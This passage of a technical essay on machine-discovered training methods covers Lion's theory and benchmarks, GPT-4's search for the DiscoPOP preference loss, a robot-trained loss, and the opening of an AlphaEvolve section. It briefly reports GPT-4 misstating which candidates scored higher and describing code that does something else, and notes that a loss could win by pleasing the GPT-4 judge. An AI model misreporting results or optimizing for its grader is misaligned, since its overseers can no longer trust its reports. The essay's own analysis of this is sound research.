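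The box problem describes Lion exactly only when the gradients are exact, but in training they come from batches and vary from step to step. A weight then rests inside the box only if its decay cancels the average sign of its blend. With $\lambda = 10$, a weight at 0.05 rests only if that average is −0.5, which means the blend is negative in 75% of steps and positive in 25%. This happens only where the typical gradient is still negative, so a larger weight would lower the loss.

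If the blend has a small mean $\mu$ and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, its average sign is about $0.8\,\mu/s$, and the weight comes to rest where

$$\mu \approx -1.25\,s\,\lambda\,\theta.$$

This is the resting point for the loss plus a penalty of $0.63\,s\lambda\theta^2$. With noise, weight decay in Lion pulls on weights everywhere in the box, and it pulls hardest on weights with noisy gradients. The result is close to the penalty that Loshchilov and Hutter derived for AdamW, which penalizes weights with large gradients more. Lizhang Chen and colleagues found that replacing Lion's sign function with one that rises smoothly from −1 to 1 adds a quadratic penalty to the box. Noise smooths the sign in a similar way.

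### The proofs and their assumptions

A box that the weights cannot leave does not guarantee that training finds a good point inside it. The loss itself is no help in a proof, because momentum can carry weights uphill for a while. Lizhang Chen and colleagues therefore looked for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that the process can only lower. Inside the box, theirs is

$$H(\theta,m) = f(\theta) + a\Big(\sum_i |m_i| - \lambda\sum_i \theta_i m_i\Big),$$

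where $a$ is a positive constant and $m$ is the running average of the negative gradient. Since $|\lambda\theta_i|$ is at most 1 in the box, the bracket is never negative, and it is zero when the momentum is zero. $H$ is thus never below the loss. The proof has two phases. Outside the box, the distance to it shrinks exponentially. Inside, $H$ falls until the weights and momentum reach a stationary point. The function was hard to find: they started from two inequalities that had to hold and worked backwards "with some guesswork".

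The simplest version of the theorem treats training as a continuous flow. The version for separate steps assumes a smooth loss, exact gradients and a stored average with a longer memory than the blend. Lion's constants of 0.99 and 0.9 meet the last condition. This version applies decay to the new weights instead of the old ones, which is equivalent to slightly lowering the learning rate, and it leaves an error that shrinks with the learning rate. In experiments consistent with the theory, all the weights of a small image network trained with $\lambda = 10$ were within ±0.1 after about 200 steps, while the weights kept growing without decay.

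Sfyraki and Wang removed the need for exact gradients. They proved that Lion is a stochastic Frank-Wolfe method, provided that the weights start inside the box. Frank and Wolfe published the original method in 1956 for minimizing a function over a limited region. Each step approximates the function by a constant slope, finds the lowest point of the region on that slope, and moves part of the way there. In a box, that point is a corner, and the weighted average above is the move towards it.

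Their measure of progress is the Frank-Wolfe gap, to which each weight contributes $|g_i|/\lambda + \theta_i g_i$. With $\lambda = 10$ and a gradient of −0.3, a weight at 0.05 contributes 0.03 − 0.015 = 0.015. A weight at the upper wall of 0.1 contributes zero, because gradient descent would push it further into the wall. The total is zero when every weight either has no gradient or is already at the wall toward which gradient descent pushes it. Such a point satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test for a candidate solution under constraints, but it may not be the best point in the box.

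With noise of bounded variance, the bound on the gap has two parts. One falls as one over the square root of the number of steps. The other depends on the noise and shrinks only with larger batches, so the main guarantee sets the batch size equal to the number of steps. Both parts also scale with the diameter of the box, which is about 17 million for 7.5 billion weights and $\lambda = 0.01$, so the theorem gives no useful bound for the large language run.

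An earlier analysis, *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024), proved that Lion converges to a KKT point at a rate of $\sqrt{d}\,K^{-1/4}$ for $d$ weights and $K$ steps, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. Stochastic gradient descent has the same dependence on $K$. The factor $\sqrt d$ is large for models with billions of weights, but it comes partly from measuring the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, which was close to $\sqrt d$ times its Euclidean length in the paper's experiments. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) notes that existing proofs for versions of Lion that spread the work over many machines typically need further assumptions.

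Lizhang Chen and colleagues were surprised that a random search had produced a rule with so much theory behind it, and they could not tell whether this was a coincidence. Part of the result is less surprising because any rule whose step is bounded by the learning rate keeps the weights in a box once decoupled decay is added. The search began with a rule of that kind. Lion also settles down inside the box, which is less automatic, and the search did not test for it.

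These results concern the training loss, and Lion's best image result came with a higher training loss, so they don't explain why Lion should beat AdamW. A separate box covers that question.

### Does the sign regularize?

To explain that result, Xiangning Chen and colleagues suggested that the sign operation adds noise to the updates, which acts as regularization. Their evidence comes from the image model that gained 1.96 points. Its training loss was 0.75 with Lion and 0.61 with AdamW, but after they added random noise to the finished weights, the average loss was 1.37 for Lion's model and 3.74 for AdamW's. A smaller increase in loss suggests that the weights are in a flatter region of the loss, which often goes with better results on new data. However, the same noise has less effect on a model with larger weights, so a comparison that accounted for weight size would be more convincing.

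The sign function is deterministic, so it can only amplify noise that already exists. If a weight's blend of momentum and current gradient hovers around zero, AdamW takes short steps, while Lion takes full steps back and forth.

An ablation in the Lion paper is evidence against the sign being the main cause of Lion's gain over AdamW. Plain sign momentum, which takes the same sign step but uses one average instead of two, scored below AdamW on both image models tested. On the larger model it reached 79.54% with a decay rate of 0.9 and 79.90% with 0.99, against 80.12% for AdamW and 80.77% for Lion. Any regularization from the sign would be present with both sign momentum and Lion, but only Lion beat AdamW. The gain depends on combining a long memory with extra weight on the newest gradient.

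There is more support for the broader claim that Lion regularizes in some way. Its gain shrank from 1.96 to 0.65 points with heavy augmentation of the training images, which itself reduces overfitting. The results for language models fit the same pattern. On two academic text collections, Lion reached AdamW's perplexity up to twice as fast. Each of those runs processed 33 billion tokens, enough for the largest model to severely overfit one of the collections. Lion and AdamW did not differ in perplexity in runs that used 300 billion tokens from a collection of 1.6 trillion, where the models had little chance to memorize the text.

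The sign may also suit some architectures better than others. Lizhang Chen and colleagues replaced it with a family of smoother functions and trained three networks. The original sign did best on a vision transformer and on GPT-2, but the order reversed on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They suspect this is because the search had used transformers. If so, the proxy tasks favored an optimizer suited to transformers, though no one had chosen them for that purpose.

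### The results in 2023

The Google comparisons were broad, and the team tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every optimizer. The table gives some additional results.

| Task | Baseline | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy | AdamW 76.34% | 76.45% |
| Large image-and-text model, ImageNet without task training | Adafactor 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Generating 256-pixel images, error score (lower is better) | AdamW 4.7 | 4.1 |
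| Fine-tuned 11-billion-weight T5, average on language tasks | AdamW 91.08 | 91.60 |

In the second row, Lion trained both the image part and the combined model. For the image generator, Lion matched AdamW's final score in 2.3 times fewer steps. Lower memory use was a more dependable benefit. A vision transformer that needed at least 16 TPU V4 chips with AdamW fitted on 8 with Lion. Steps also ran 2 to 15% faster with Lion.

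Lion's advantage over AdamW depended heavily on batch size. For one image model, AdamW did best with 256 images per batch and Lion with 4,096. At 32,000 images per batch, Lion scored 77.9% and AdamW 75.4%. Below 64, Lion probably has no advantage. This pattern fits the theory, in which larger batches reduce the noise term, but AdamW's accuracy also falls as batches grow, and the experiment does not show how much each effect contributes to Lion's lead.

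For the three language models trained on 300 billion tokens, the baseline was Adafactor, a version of Adam that uses less memory, so these runs did not compare Lion with AdamW directly. Lion did better on tasks where the model sees one example. The 7.5-billion-weight model averaged 24.7 with Lion and 24.1 with Adafactor on generation, and 61.7 and 61.3 on comprehension. The margins are small and cover only a few tasks, and the Google team called perplexity arguably the more reliable measure.

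### Muon and the years since

The main new rival to AdamW is Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues designed by hand in 2024 as a simpler relative of an older method called Shampoo. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and Muon replaces a layer's accumulated gradient with the nearest matrix that stretches every direction equally. For the gradient

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

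which stretches one diagonal direction by 3 and the other by 1, Muon's step is the identity matrix, so both directions get the same change. Lion's step has a 1 in every position. That matrix stretches the dominant direction by 2 and the weaker one by 0, so Lion ignores the weaker direction completely.

The theory of Lion also covers Muon, an optimizer designed by people. Sfyraki and Wang showed that Muon with weight decay is the same Frank-Wolfe method on a different region, the set of matrices that stretch no vector by more than a factor of $1/\lambda$. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2026) reached the same conclusion by extending the Lyapunov argument for Lion.

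Comparisons of Lion and Muon outside Google have been small. Sfyraki and Wang trained a small language model on Shakespeare and counted the steps needed to bring the validation loss below 1.47. Lion took 3,650 and Muon 4,250. When they first clipped the gradients, shortening unusually long ones, Lion took 2,950 and Muon 4,000. The evolved program had contained a similar clipping statement until the Google team removed it, and at least on this task, clipping was useful. But the text is tiny, and step counts don't include the time each step takes, so Lion's lead here predicts little about large models.

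Larger-scale benchmarks have made researchers more careful about such claims. Ranganath reviewed the field in 2026 and warned that a new optimizer may beat AdamW on small models but lose its lead once both are well tuned on large ones. Differences in data, schedule, precision and tuning effort also make published gains hard to compare. Lion's record is similar, with a twofold speedup on an academic collection but no difference in perplexity at 300 billion tokens.

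In 2023, Google used Lion in production to train the model that predicts clicks on search ads, and MosaicML used it to train MPT-7B, an open language model. According to Ranganath, AdamW remains the reference optimizer in most training pipelines for large language models. Among developers who have moved away from AdamW, the more prominent recent examples use Muon rather than Lion. Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon in 2025 for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, and the Tucano team chose Muon for their Portuguese models. Lion is still a workable option when memory is limited or batches are large, but MPT-7B remains the best-known language model trained with it.

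## How GPT-4 wrote the DiscoPOP preference losses, and what they reward, 2024

Lu and colleagues found DiscoPOP by having GPT-4 propose loss functions for preference training, a late stage in which a language model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. GPT-4 saw the scores of earlier candidates and wrote each new one as Python code. The search that led to Lion, by contrast, changed programs at random.

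### Preference training and the DPO loss

Before this stage, the model has learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers. A frozen copy of it serves as the reference model. Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one that a rater preferred and one that the rater rejected.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a reward model that gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$. Under this model, a rater chooses $y_w$ over $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximize the score of its answers minus a penalty, scaled by a constant $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model.

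In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues merged the two phases into one. The penalized problem has a known ideal solution, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ plus a constant that is the same for both answers to a prompt. The difference between the two rewards is therefore $\beta\rho$, where

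$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

Putting $\beta\rho$ into the sigmoid and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

$$f_{\text{DPO}}(\beta\rho) = \log\big(1+e^{-\beta\rho}\big).$$

Suppose training raises the log probability of the preferred answer from −120 to −115 and lowers that of the rejected answer from −100 to −103. Then $\rho = 5 + 3 = 8$. With $\beta = 0.05$, $\beta\rho$ is 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% chance that a rater prefers the preferred answer, and the loss is 0.51. The model is still far more likely to write the rejected answer, but this doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on changes from the reference model.

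The value of $\rho$ would also be 8 if both answers became less likely, the preferred one by 10 and the rejected one by 18. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) reports that preferred answers became less likely during DPO training even as the model got better at ranking the pairs. Adding a strong enough term that trains the model to predict the preferred answer stopped the decline but made the ranking considerably less accurate. Any loss that depends only on $\rho$, including DiscoPOP, has the same value for a given $\rho$ whether the preferred answer became more or less likely.

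Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes DPO as two steps, collecting pairs and optimizing the loss, and calls it easier than PPO. This simplicity also suits an outer loop, since each trial is one ordinary training run. DPO's logarithmic form follows from the assumption about how raters choose, but other functions of $\beta\rho$ can also teach a model to favor preferred answers. Earlier losses included SLiC, which uses $\max(0, 1-\beta\rho)$, and IPO, which uses $(\beta\rho-1)^2$. By 2025 there were so many variants that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sorted them along four dimensions. Lu and colleagues wanted GPT-4 to find a better function $f$.

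### GPT-4 in the outer loop

The prompt told GPT-4 to act as a machine learning researcher who knows the literature on classification losses, and to be creative. GPT-4 had to reply with its reasoning, a name for the new loss, and the code. For each pair of answers, the code takes the log probability of each answer under the model being trained and under the reference model, and returns a loss. GPT-4 also saw the code and scores of four losses designed by people: DPO, SLiC, IPO and KTO.

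Each proposal then went through the same steps:

1. Software ran unit tests, for example that the function returned one loss per pair. If the code failed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again.
2. The new loss replaced DPO in an existing recipe for a 7-billion-weight model, Zephyr 7B Gemma, which trains on about 7,000 preference pairs. Every other setting stayed the same, including AdamW and $\beta = 0.05$.
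3. The trained model answered the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 0 to 10. The average grade was the fitness.
4. GPT-4 received the fitness and a request for the next loss.

A training run took about 30 minutes on eight GPUs, so the roughly 100 candidates needed about 400 GPU-hours, compared with 3,000 chip-days for Lion. The Lion search trained tiny transformers, whereas every trial here used a full-sized model and real preference data. The set of 80 questions stood in for the real task. Based on the batch sizes Lu and colleagues give, each run updated the weights only about 110 times.

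The researchers first tried the method on small color photographs. GPT-4 began with a softened cross-entropy, then tried a squared error, and then combined the two. The best three losses also worked on other networks and in runs 20 times longer. When GPT-4 received no scores, its proposals were worse and it did not refine them.

### Seven losses and a winner in sixth place

Lu and colleagues listed the seven best discovered losses under the names GPT-4 gave them. The table adds win rates against GPT-4, with standard errors, for models trained with each loss. They come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a held-out test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares two models' answers to single instructions. The last column corrects for GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long answers.

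| Loss | MT-Bench | Win rate, % | Length-controlled, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, their own run | 7.888 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 12.81 ± 0.66 |
| DPO, model released by Hugging Face | 7.810 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 14.73 ± 0.71 |
| SLiC | 7.881 | 10.67 ± 0.94 | 13.16 ± 0.69 |
| KTO | 7.603 | 12.57 ± 1.00 | 13.58 ± 0.67 |
| Dynamic Blended Adaptive Quantile (DBAQL) | 7.978 | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 11.41 ± 0.57 |
| Adaptive Quantile (AQL) | 7.953 | 11.11 ± 0.96 | 13.63 ± 0.68 |
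| Performance Adaptive Decay Logistic (PADLL) | 7.941 | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 14.89 ± 0.66 |
| Adaptive Quantile Feedback (AQFL) | 7.931 | 13.63 ± 1.05 | 15.55 ± 0.71 |
| Combined Exponential + Logistic (CELL) | 7.925 | 10.27 ± 0.93 | 12.26 ± 0.61 |
| Log Ratio Modulated (DiscoPOP) | 7.916 | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 14.78 ± 0.67 |
| Policy Focused (PFL) | 7.900 | 8.15 ± 0.83 | 10.67 ± 0.57 |

All seven losses beat DPO on the score used in the search, but four did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval. DiscoPOP's lead on MT-Bench is 0.028, or fewer than five points in total over 160 grades. The two DPO models, trained with the same recipe, differ by 0.078.

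The top-scoring loss, DBAQL, is nearly DPO itself. It blends the DPO loss with an exponential one, and its code sets the DPO share from the variance of $\rho$ within a batch, which was two pairs per chip. Once the two values of $\rho$ differ by 4, that share is above 99.9%, and the loss is effectively DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.056 instead of 0.05. A gap of 0.09 between these two almost identical losses was enough for first place, so the order within the list carries little information.

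On AlpacaEval, DiscoPOP leads the DPO run by 2.0 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.4, so the lead could well be chance. PADLL's lead of 2.8 points is twice its standard error. After correcting for length, DiscoPOP and the released DPO model score about the same. DiscoPOP did best against the reference model, with a length-controlled win rate of 65.18%, compared with 63.34% for the DPO run. Both standard errors were about 0.3, but they cover only the evaluation, not variation between training runs. The released DPO model scored 59.88% on the same measure, so the two DPO models differed by more than DiscoPOP and the DPO run did.

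The second held-out task was to summarize Reddit posts, after training on about 8,000 pairs. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the human-chosen ones on 694 posts. It preferred the model's summary 88.27% of the time for DPO, 87.63% for DiscoPOP and 88.54% for PADLL, with standard errors of about 1.1 percentage points. After correction for length, these rates were 82.82% for DPO, 81.88% for DiscoPOP and 76.13% for PADLL. In the third task, GPT-2 learned to write positive movie reviews. With $\beta$ between 0.025 and 0.1, DiscoPOP got more positive reviews than DPO while staying closer to the reference model.

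DBAQL had the highest fitness score, but it loses to DPO on AlpacaEval, and Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP based on the held-out results. Because they used those results to help choose the loss, the tests were no longer fully held out, and DiscoPOP's published scores are probably slightly too high.

### What GPT-4 said and what its code did

The printed log of the run that found PADLL includes GPT-4's reasons for its proposals. Of the first 18, four failed the unit tests and one, PADLL, scored higher than DPO.

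GPT-4 misread several results. Its first proposal scored 7.709, and GPT-4 wrote that this loss had outperformed SLiC and IPO, although both had higher scores in its prompt. It described a later loss, which scored 7.7375, as slightly better than DPO, which scored 7.8875. One proposal was meant to give less weight to "older samples", but the code reduced the weight by position in the batch, which is unrelated to age. With two pairs per chip, that loss is DPO with weights of 47% and 53%, and it scored 7.872. GPT-4 took this for a slight improvement and built on it.

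For the next proposal, PADLL, GPT-4 reasoned that pairs on which the model and the preference label strongly disagree might be outliers or errors and should count for less. Its code multiplies the DPO loss by 0.9 when $\rho$ is zero or positive and by 0.45 when it is negative. The common factor hardly matters because AdamW cancels it, so PADLL is in effect DPO with half weight for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way relative to the reference model. This roughly matches GPT-4's reasoning, except that the code halves the weight of all such pairs, including those with only slight disagreement.

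The other discoveries match their descriptions less well. DBAQL computes a "moving quantile" that no later line uses; the raw Lion program also had statements with no effect. The quantile in AQL resets to 0.5 each time the function runs, so it barely moves. PFL leaves out $\beta$. According to a comment in the DiscoPOP code, the blend depends on the magnitude of the log ratio, but the code uses a sigmoid, which gives opposite weights to 5 and −5 even though their magnitudes are equal.

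### The hump in DiscoPOP

DiscoPOP blends the DPO loss with an exponential loss:

$$f(\beta\rho) = \big(1-s\big)\log\big(1+e^{-\beta\rho}\big) + s\,e^{-\beta\rho}, \qquad s = \sigma(\beta\rho/\tau), \quad \tau = 0.05.$$

The loss is close to DPO's when the model has moved towards the rejected answer, where $s$ is near 0, and close to exponential when it has moved towards the preferred answer, where $s$ is near 1.

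Two printed versions of this formula have a wrong sign. One gives the first factor as $s - 1$, which would make the loss fall without limit as the model came to prefer rejected answers. The other has $e^{+\beta\rho}$ in place of $e^{-\beta\rho}$, which would penalize the model for getting pairs right. GPT-4's code matches the formula above.

The table compares the losses at $\beta = 0.05$, the value used in the search. The slope is taken with respect to $\beta\rho$, so gradient descent increases $\rho$ where the slope is negative and decreases it where the slope is positive.

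| $\rho$ | DPO loss | DPO slope | DiscoPOP loss | DiscoPOP slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.313 | −0.73 | 1.313 | −0.73 |
| −5 | 0.826 | −0.56 | 0.829 | −0.51 |
| −2.37 | 0.754 | −0.53 | 0.786 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.693 | −0.50 | 0.847 | +0.78 |
| 1.44 | 0.658 | −0.48 | 0.878 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.576 | −0.44 | 0.777 | −0.75 |
| 20 | 0.313 | −0.27 | 0.368 | −0.37 |

The DPO loss always decreases as $\rho$ increases, but the DiscoPOP loss has a local minimum at $\rho = -2.37$ ($\beta\rho \approx -0.12$) and a local maximum at $\rho = 1.44$ ($\beta\rho \approx 0.07$). It rises between these points because weight shifts from the DPO loss to the exponential loss, which is larger. At $\rho = 0$, the DPO loss is 0.69 and the exponential loss is 1. The shift raises the total faster than the fall in either loss lowers it.

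Training starts at $\rho = 0$ because the model and the reference model are still identical. This point lies between the dip and the hump. Lu and colleagues write that the function surprisingly has "negative gradients" there, but the slope is positive because the loss rises from the dip to the hump. A negative slope would be no surprise, since DPO has one too. Their wording makes sense if it means that descent moves $\rho$ down, towards the rejected answer.

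The effect covers every pair at the first update. All pairs start with $\rho = 0$, so the gradient for the whole batch is DPO's gradient multiplied by −1.57. AdamW's first step doesn't depend on the gradient's size, so apart from weight decay it is the exact opposite of the step DPO would take.

### Why training gets past it

DiscoPOP produced good models even though it initially pushes them toward the wrong preferences. In the movie-review experiment, about 92% of the training pairs were beyond the hump in the loss curve, on the correct side.

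The most likely reason is that the hump is tiny on the scale of a whole answer. An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so for an answer of 200 tokens, $\rho$ reaches 1.44 if each token becomes 0.7% more likely. A single update could therefore carry a pair across the hump or far below the dip. Pairs below the dip get the usual push upward. Because all pairs share the same weights, the average loss matters more than the loss of any one pair. If $\rho$ followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, the average loss would have no hump and would fall steadily as the mean of $\rho$ rose. If this explanation is right, the first few updates go the wrong way, the pairs react differently and spread out, and from then on the average push is correct. This is conjecture, but a record of $\rho$ over the first 20 updates would test it.

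Lu and colleagues also suggest that the hump might act as a curriculum or add useful randomness, and that pairs with doubtful labels collect in the dip. They give some evidence for the last idea. In the movie-review data, 1.35% of the pairs lay between the dip and the hump, and the two reviews in such a pair differed in positivity by only 0.98 on average, compared with 3.86 over all pairs. But pairs below the dip, which the model ranked clearly wrong, also differed little, by 1.14 on average. (The printed table gives 1.14 for the pairs above the hump, but the overall average comes out right only if that row is swapped with the one for pairs below the dip.) Any loss would leave a model unsure about two similar reviews, so the dip may not be the reason these pairs ended up there. Repeating the count for a model trained with DPO would help to decide this.

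The log also contains a close variant of DiscoPOP, which GPT-4 proposed earlier in the run that found PADLL. It is the same blend with SLiC's loss, $1-\beta\rho$, in place of the exponential. The two functions are almost equal near zero, so the variant has nearly the same hump, but it scored 7.669, well below DPO. It differs from DiscoPOP mainly when $\rho$ is large, because its push fades as $\rho$ passes 20 while DiscoPOP's does not. Each score comes from one run, but a hump is evidently not enough to make a loss good.

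### Failures at low and high β

GPT-4's code computes the blend as $s = \sigma(\rho)$, without $\tau$. Lu and colleagues rewrote this as $\sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)$ so that the loss would depend only on $\beta\rho$, and set $\tau$ to 0.05 so that the loss would stay the same at the $\beta$ used in the search. The two versions differ at any other $\beta$, and the movie-review experiments used the rewritten one.

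With $\beta = 0.01$, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews. Lu and colleagues think it was trapped in the dip, and the positions of the dip and hump support this explanation. Both stay at the same values of $\beta\rho$, so at $\beta = 0.01$ they lie at $\rho = -11.9$ and $\rho = 7.2$, five times as far from zero as in the search. The pairs would have to spread out five times as much before the hump averaged away. In GPT-4's version, the dip would be at about −4.1 and the hump at about 3.4. The human correction therefore made the trap 2.5 times as wide at this setting, although the model might have got stuck in the narrower trap too.

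With $\beta$ at 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked, training collapsed, and the outputs were no longer valid numbers. Lu and colleagues suspect a large gradient near the hump and suggest clipping it. But DiscoPOP's slope with respect to $\beta\rho$ never exceeds 1 in absolute value, the same limit as DPO's, so its gradients should not be unusually large.

An overflow in the code seems a likelier cause. The function computes $e^{-\beta\rho}$ for every pair, even when that term's weight in the blend rounds to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic the exponential becomes infinite when $-\beta\rho$ exceeds about 88.7. Multiplying infinity by a zero weight gives NaN (not a number), and a single NaN ruins the whole update. With $\beta = 0.05$ this needs a $\rho$ below −1,770, which is very unlikely, but with $\beta = 2.5$ a $\rho$ of −36 is enough. If this is the cause, clipping gradients would not help, but capping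 the exponent would.

### Close calls

The hump matters only near the start, so the rest of the curve says more about what DiscoPOP rewards. Suppose that a data set contains many similar pairs, a short answer against a long one for example, and that raters choose the short answer in a share $p$ of them. A model that treats all these pairs alike has to settle on one value of $\beta\rho$. For DPO the best value is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, at which the implied chance that a rater prefers the short answer is exactly $p$. For DiscoPOP, away from the hump, the best value satisfies

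$$u(1+u) = \frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad u = e^{-\beta\rho}.$$

| Raters who choose the short answer | DPO | DiscoPOP | PADLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.48 or −0.48 | 0.69 or −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.79 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.29 | 2.89 |

When raters are evenly split, the DPO loss is lowest for a model that stays neutral, while the DiscoPOP and PADLL losses are lowest for a model that favors either response. When raters slightly prefer one response, DiscoPOP and PADLL are lowest for a model that prefers it more strongly than the raters do. When raters are nearly unanimous, DiscoPOP and DPO are lowest at almost the same strength of preference.

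This happens because the two discovered losses emphasize different pairs than DPO does. DPO pushes 0.78 times as hard on a pair where the model has moved towards the rater's choice ($\rho = 5$) as on one where it has moved away from it ($\rho = -5$). The ratio is 1.48 for DiscoPOP and 1.56 for PADLL. Both discovered losses strengthen preferences that the model is already picking up and treat its disagreements with the raters more like labeling errors.

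The emphasis may well explain why these two losses did better than the other blends. CELL mixes the same two functions as DiscoPOP in fixed halves, with no hump. The gradient of its exponential part grows without limit on pairs the model gets badly wrong, so a few mislabeled pairs can dominate an update. CELL scored slightly higher than DiscoPOP on MT-Bench, but its length-controlled win rate against the reference model was 57.48%, compared with 65.18% for DiscoPOP. Only two losses support the pattern, however, and AQFL did well on AlpacaEval without this emphasis, although it did much worse than DPO at summarizing.

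Lu and colleagues compare the training curves of DiscoPOP, DPO, SLiC and PADLL. Of these four losses, DiscoPOP had the worst accuracy at ranking held-out preference pairs. Accuracy on these pairs was not closely related to MT-Bench scores, and the search rewarded only MT-Bench. Someone who wanted to use the trained model's $\beta\rho$ to estimate human preference would have good reason to choose DPO.

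### A preference loss from a three-legged robot

Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Loss Landscapes in Preference Optimization*, searched for preference losses without a language model and mostly without language. DiscoPOP changes the outer function and keeps the logarithms inside $\rho$. They started from the opposite end, keeping the log-sigmoid and replacing the logarithm with an increasing function $\phi^{-1}$:

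$$\log\sigma\big(\phi^{-1}(\pi(y_w)) - \phi^{-1}(\pi(y_l))\big).$$

The form without a reference model adds a term that directly rewards the preferred answer. The replacement function $\phi$ has a justification like DPO's, since each choice of $\phi$ corresponds to a different penalty for moving away from the reference. A small neural network represented $\phi$, and evolution strategies adjusted its weights.

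Their inner loop trained simulated robots from ranked pairs of movements. In one task, a four-legged robot that could already walk had to learn to walk without using one leg. The fitness was the reward that the trained robot earned in the simulator, so it did not depend on a judge's preferences. The table shows the average reward of 25 robots. For comparison, the walker earns 1,700 before this training and an expert earns 3,900. The baseline is ORPO, a hand-designed loss related to DPO.

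| Preference data | ORPO | Discovered loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3,277 | 3,473 |
| 10% of labels flipped | 2,675 | 3,837 |
| Mixed good and bad movements | 2,425 | 3,485 |

The loss that evolved on flipped labels takes large steps only for pairs where the robot already clearly favors the chosen movement. PADLL does something similar, and GPT-4 gave the same reason for it, that disagreement may indicate a bad label. For the robot loss, a controlled experiment supports this explanation, because the experimenters added the bad labels themselves.

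The transfer to language models was weaker. The first version of the paper reports results for a 7-billion-weight model trained on the preference data that Lu and colleagues had used, with half of the answers replaced by those of a smaller model. The model trained with the loss from the robot ranked 62% of test pairs correctly, compared with 57% for ORPO, and won 53% of head-to-head comparisons. With about 800 questions, 53% is less than two standard errors from an even result.

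The current version widens the search to include the outer function, which GPT-4 had rewritten. On the robot task, most of the gain came from this change. On language models, the losses with a learned outer function did poorly, those that kept the log-sigmoid only matched an existing hand-designed loss, and a new loss that Alfano and colleagues designed by hand did best. The robot task used far less compute per trial than Lu and colleagues' search, which needed eight GPUs for half an hour, but the losses it selected did not carry over well to language models. Lu and colleagues tested every candidate on a language model, but their scores were too noisy to tell the candidates apart.

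### DiscoPOP since 2024

DiscoPOP is now an option in Hugging Face's TRL library. Mintlify's *dpo trainer*, a copy of the library's documentation, lists it as a "loss discovered by LLMs" among more than half a dozen alternatives to the standard DPO loss. The default $\beta$ on that page is 0.1, twice the value used in the search but within the range where DiscoPOP trained well on movie reviews.

DiscoPOP's inclusion in a library is weak evidence that people use it, and newer work does not necessarily use it as a baseline. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) compares its own loss with DPO, SimPO and AlphaDPO, all designed by people, but not with DiscoPOP. An 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model trained with the 2026 paper's loss reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.35% on AlpacaEval 2.0. DiscoPOP's 14.78% came from an older and weaker starting model, so the gap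 is not evidence that either loss is better. A fair test would train the same current model separately with each loss, over several random seeds and with $\beta$ tuned for each.

### GPT-4's share of the design

GPT-4 had almost sole control of one of the six design decisions, which losses to propose. It wrote every candidate, including the constants, and could change many lines at once, whereas Lion's software changed one. People chose the inputs, the fixed $\beta$, the four losses in the prompt, the questions and the winner, and they added $\tau$ afterwards. GPT-4 also judged the results, so a loss could score well by training a model to give answers that GPT-4 rates higher than people do. AlpacaEval would not reveal this because its judge is from the same model family.

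The search could in principle cover any loss that can be written in Python, but GPT-4 stayed near the literature that the prompt had told it to use. Most of its proposals modify DPO with a margin, a weight or a second known loss.

PADLL looks more like goal-directed design than DiscoPOP does. GPT-4 wrote down a reason before writing the code, the code broadly follows that reason, and the same remedy helped in the robot experiments when labels were wrong. But GPT-4 predicted only a higher score, and it got the idea from a result it had misread. Nobody set out to create DiscoPOP's hump. GPT-4 did not mention it in its comment, and Lu and colleagues discovered it when they analyzed the finished loss.

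The search selected DiscoPOP based on GPT-4's grades on 80 questions, where its lead was within the noise, and people then selected it for its results elsewhere. Like DPO, the loss rewards a model for moving towards preferred answers, but it also rewards taking a firm side where raters are divided. If a company used it to train an assistant on questions where people really disagree, the assistant would have stronger leanings than the raters had, and the win rates in these experiments would not show this.

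## AlphaEvolve and the kernels that train Gemini, 2025 to 2026

Kernels are easier to rank than GPT-4's preference losses because the outer loop can time each candidate. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a search system in which Gemini language models propose changes to code. One of its results sped up a routine that Google uses to train Gemini.

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, a DeepMind system from 2023 that evolved single Python functions of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model. According to the *AlphaEvolve* white paper (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), the newer system can change whole files with hundreds of lines and typically needs thousands of samples. It can therefore spend around 100 compute-hours scoring one candidate.

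### One pass through the loop

A person first supplies a program that works, even if badly, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The person also writes instructions and an evaluator, a function that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. Then the system repeats these steps:

1. The database of scored programs supplies a parent program and some earlier programs as inspiration.
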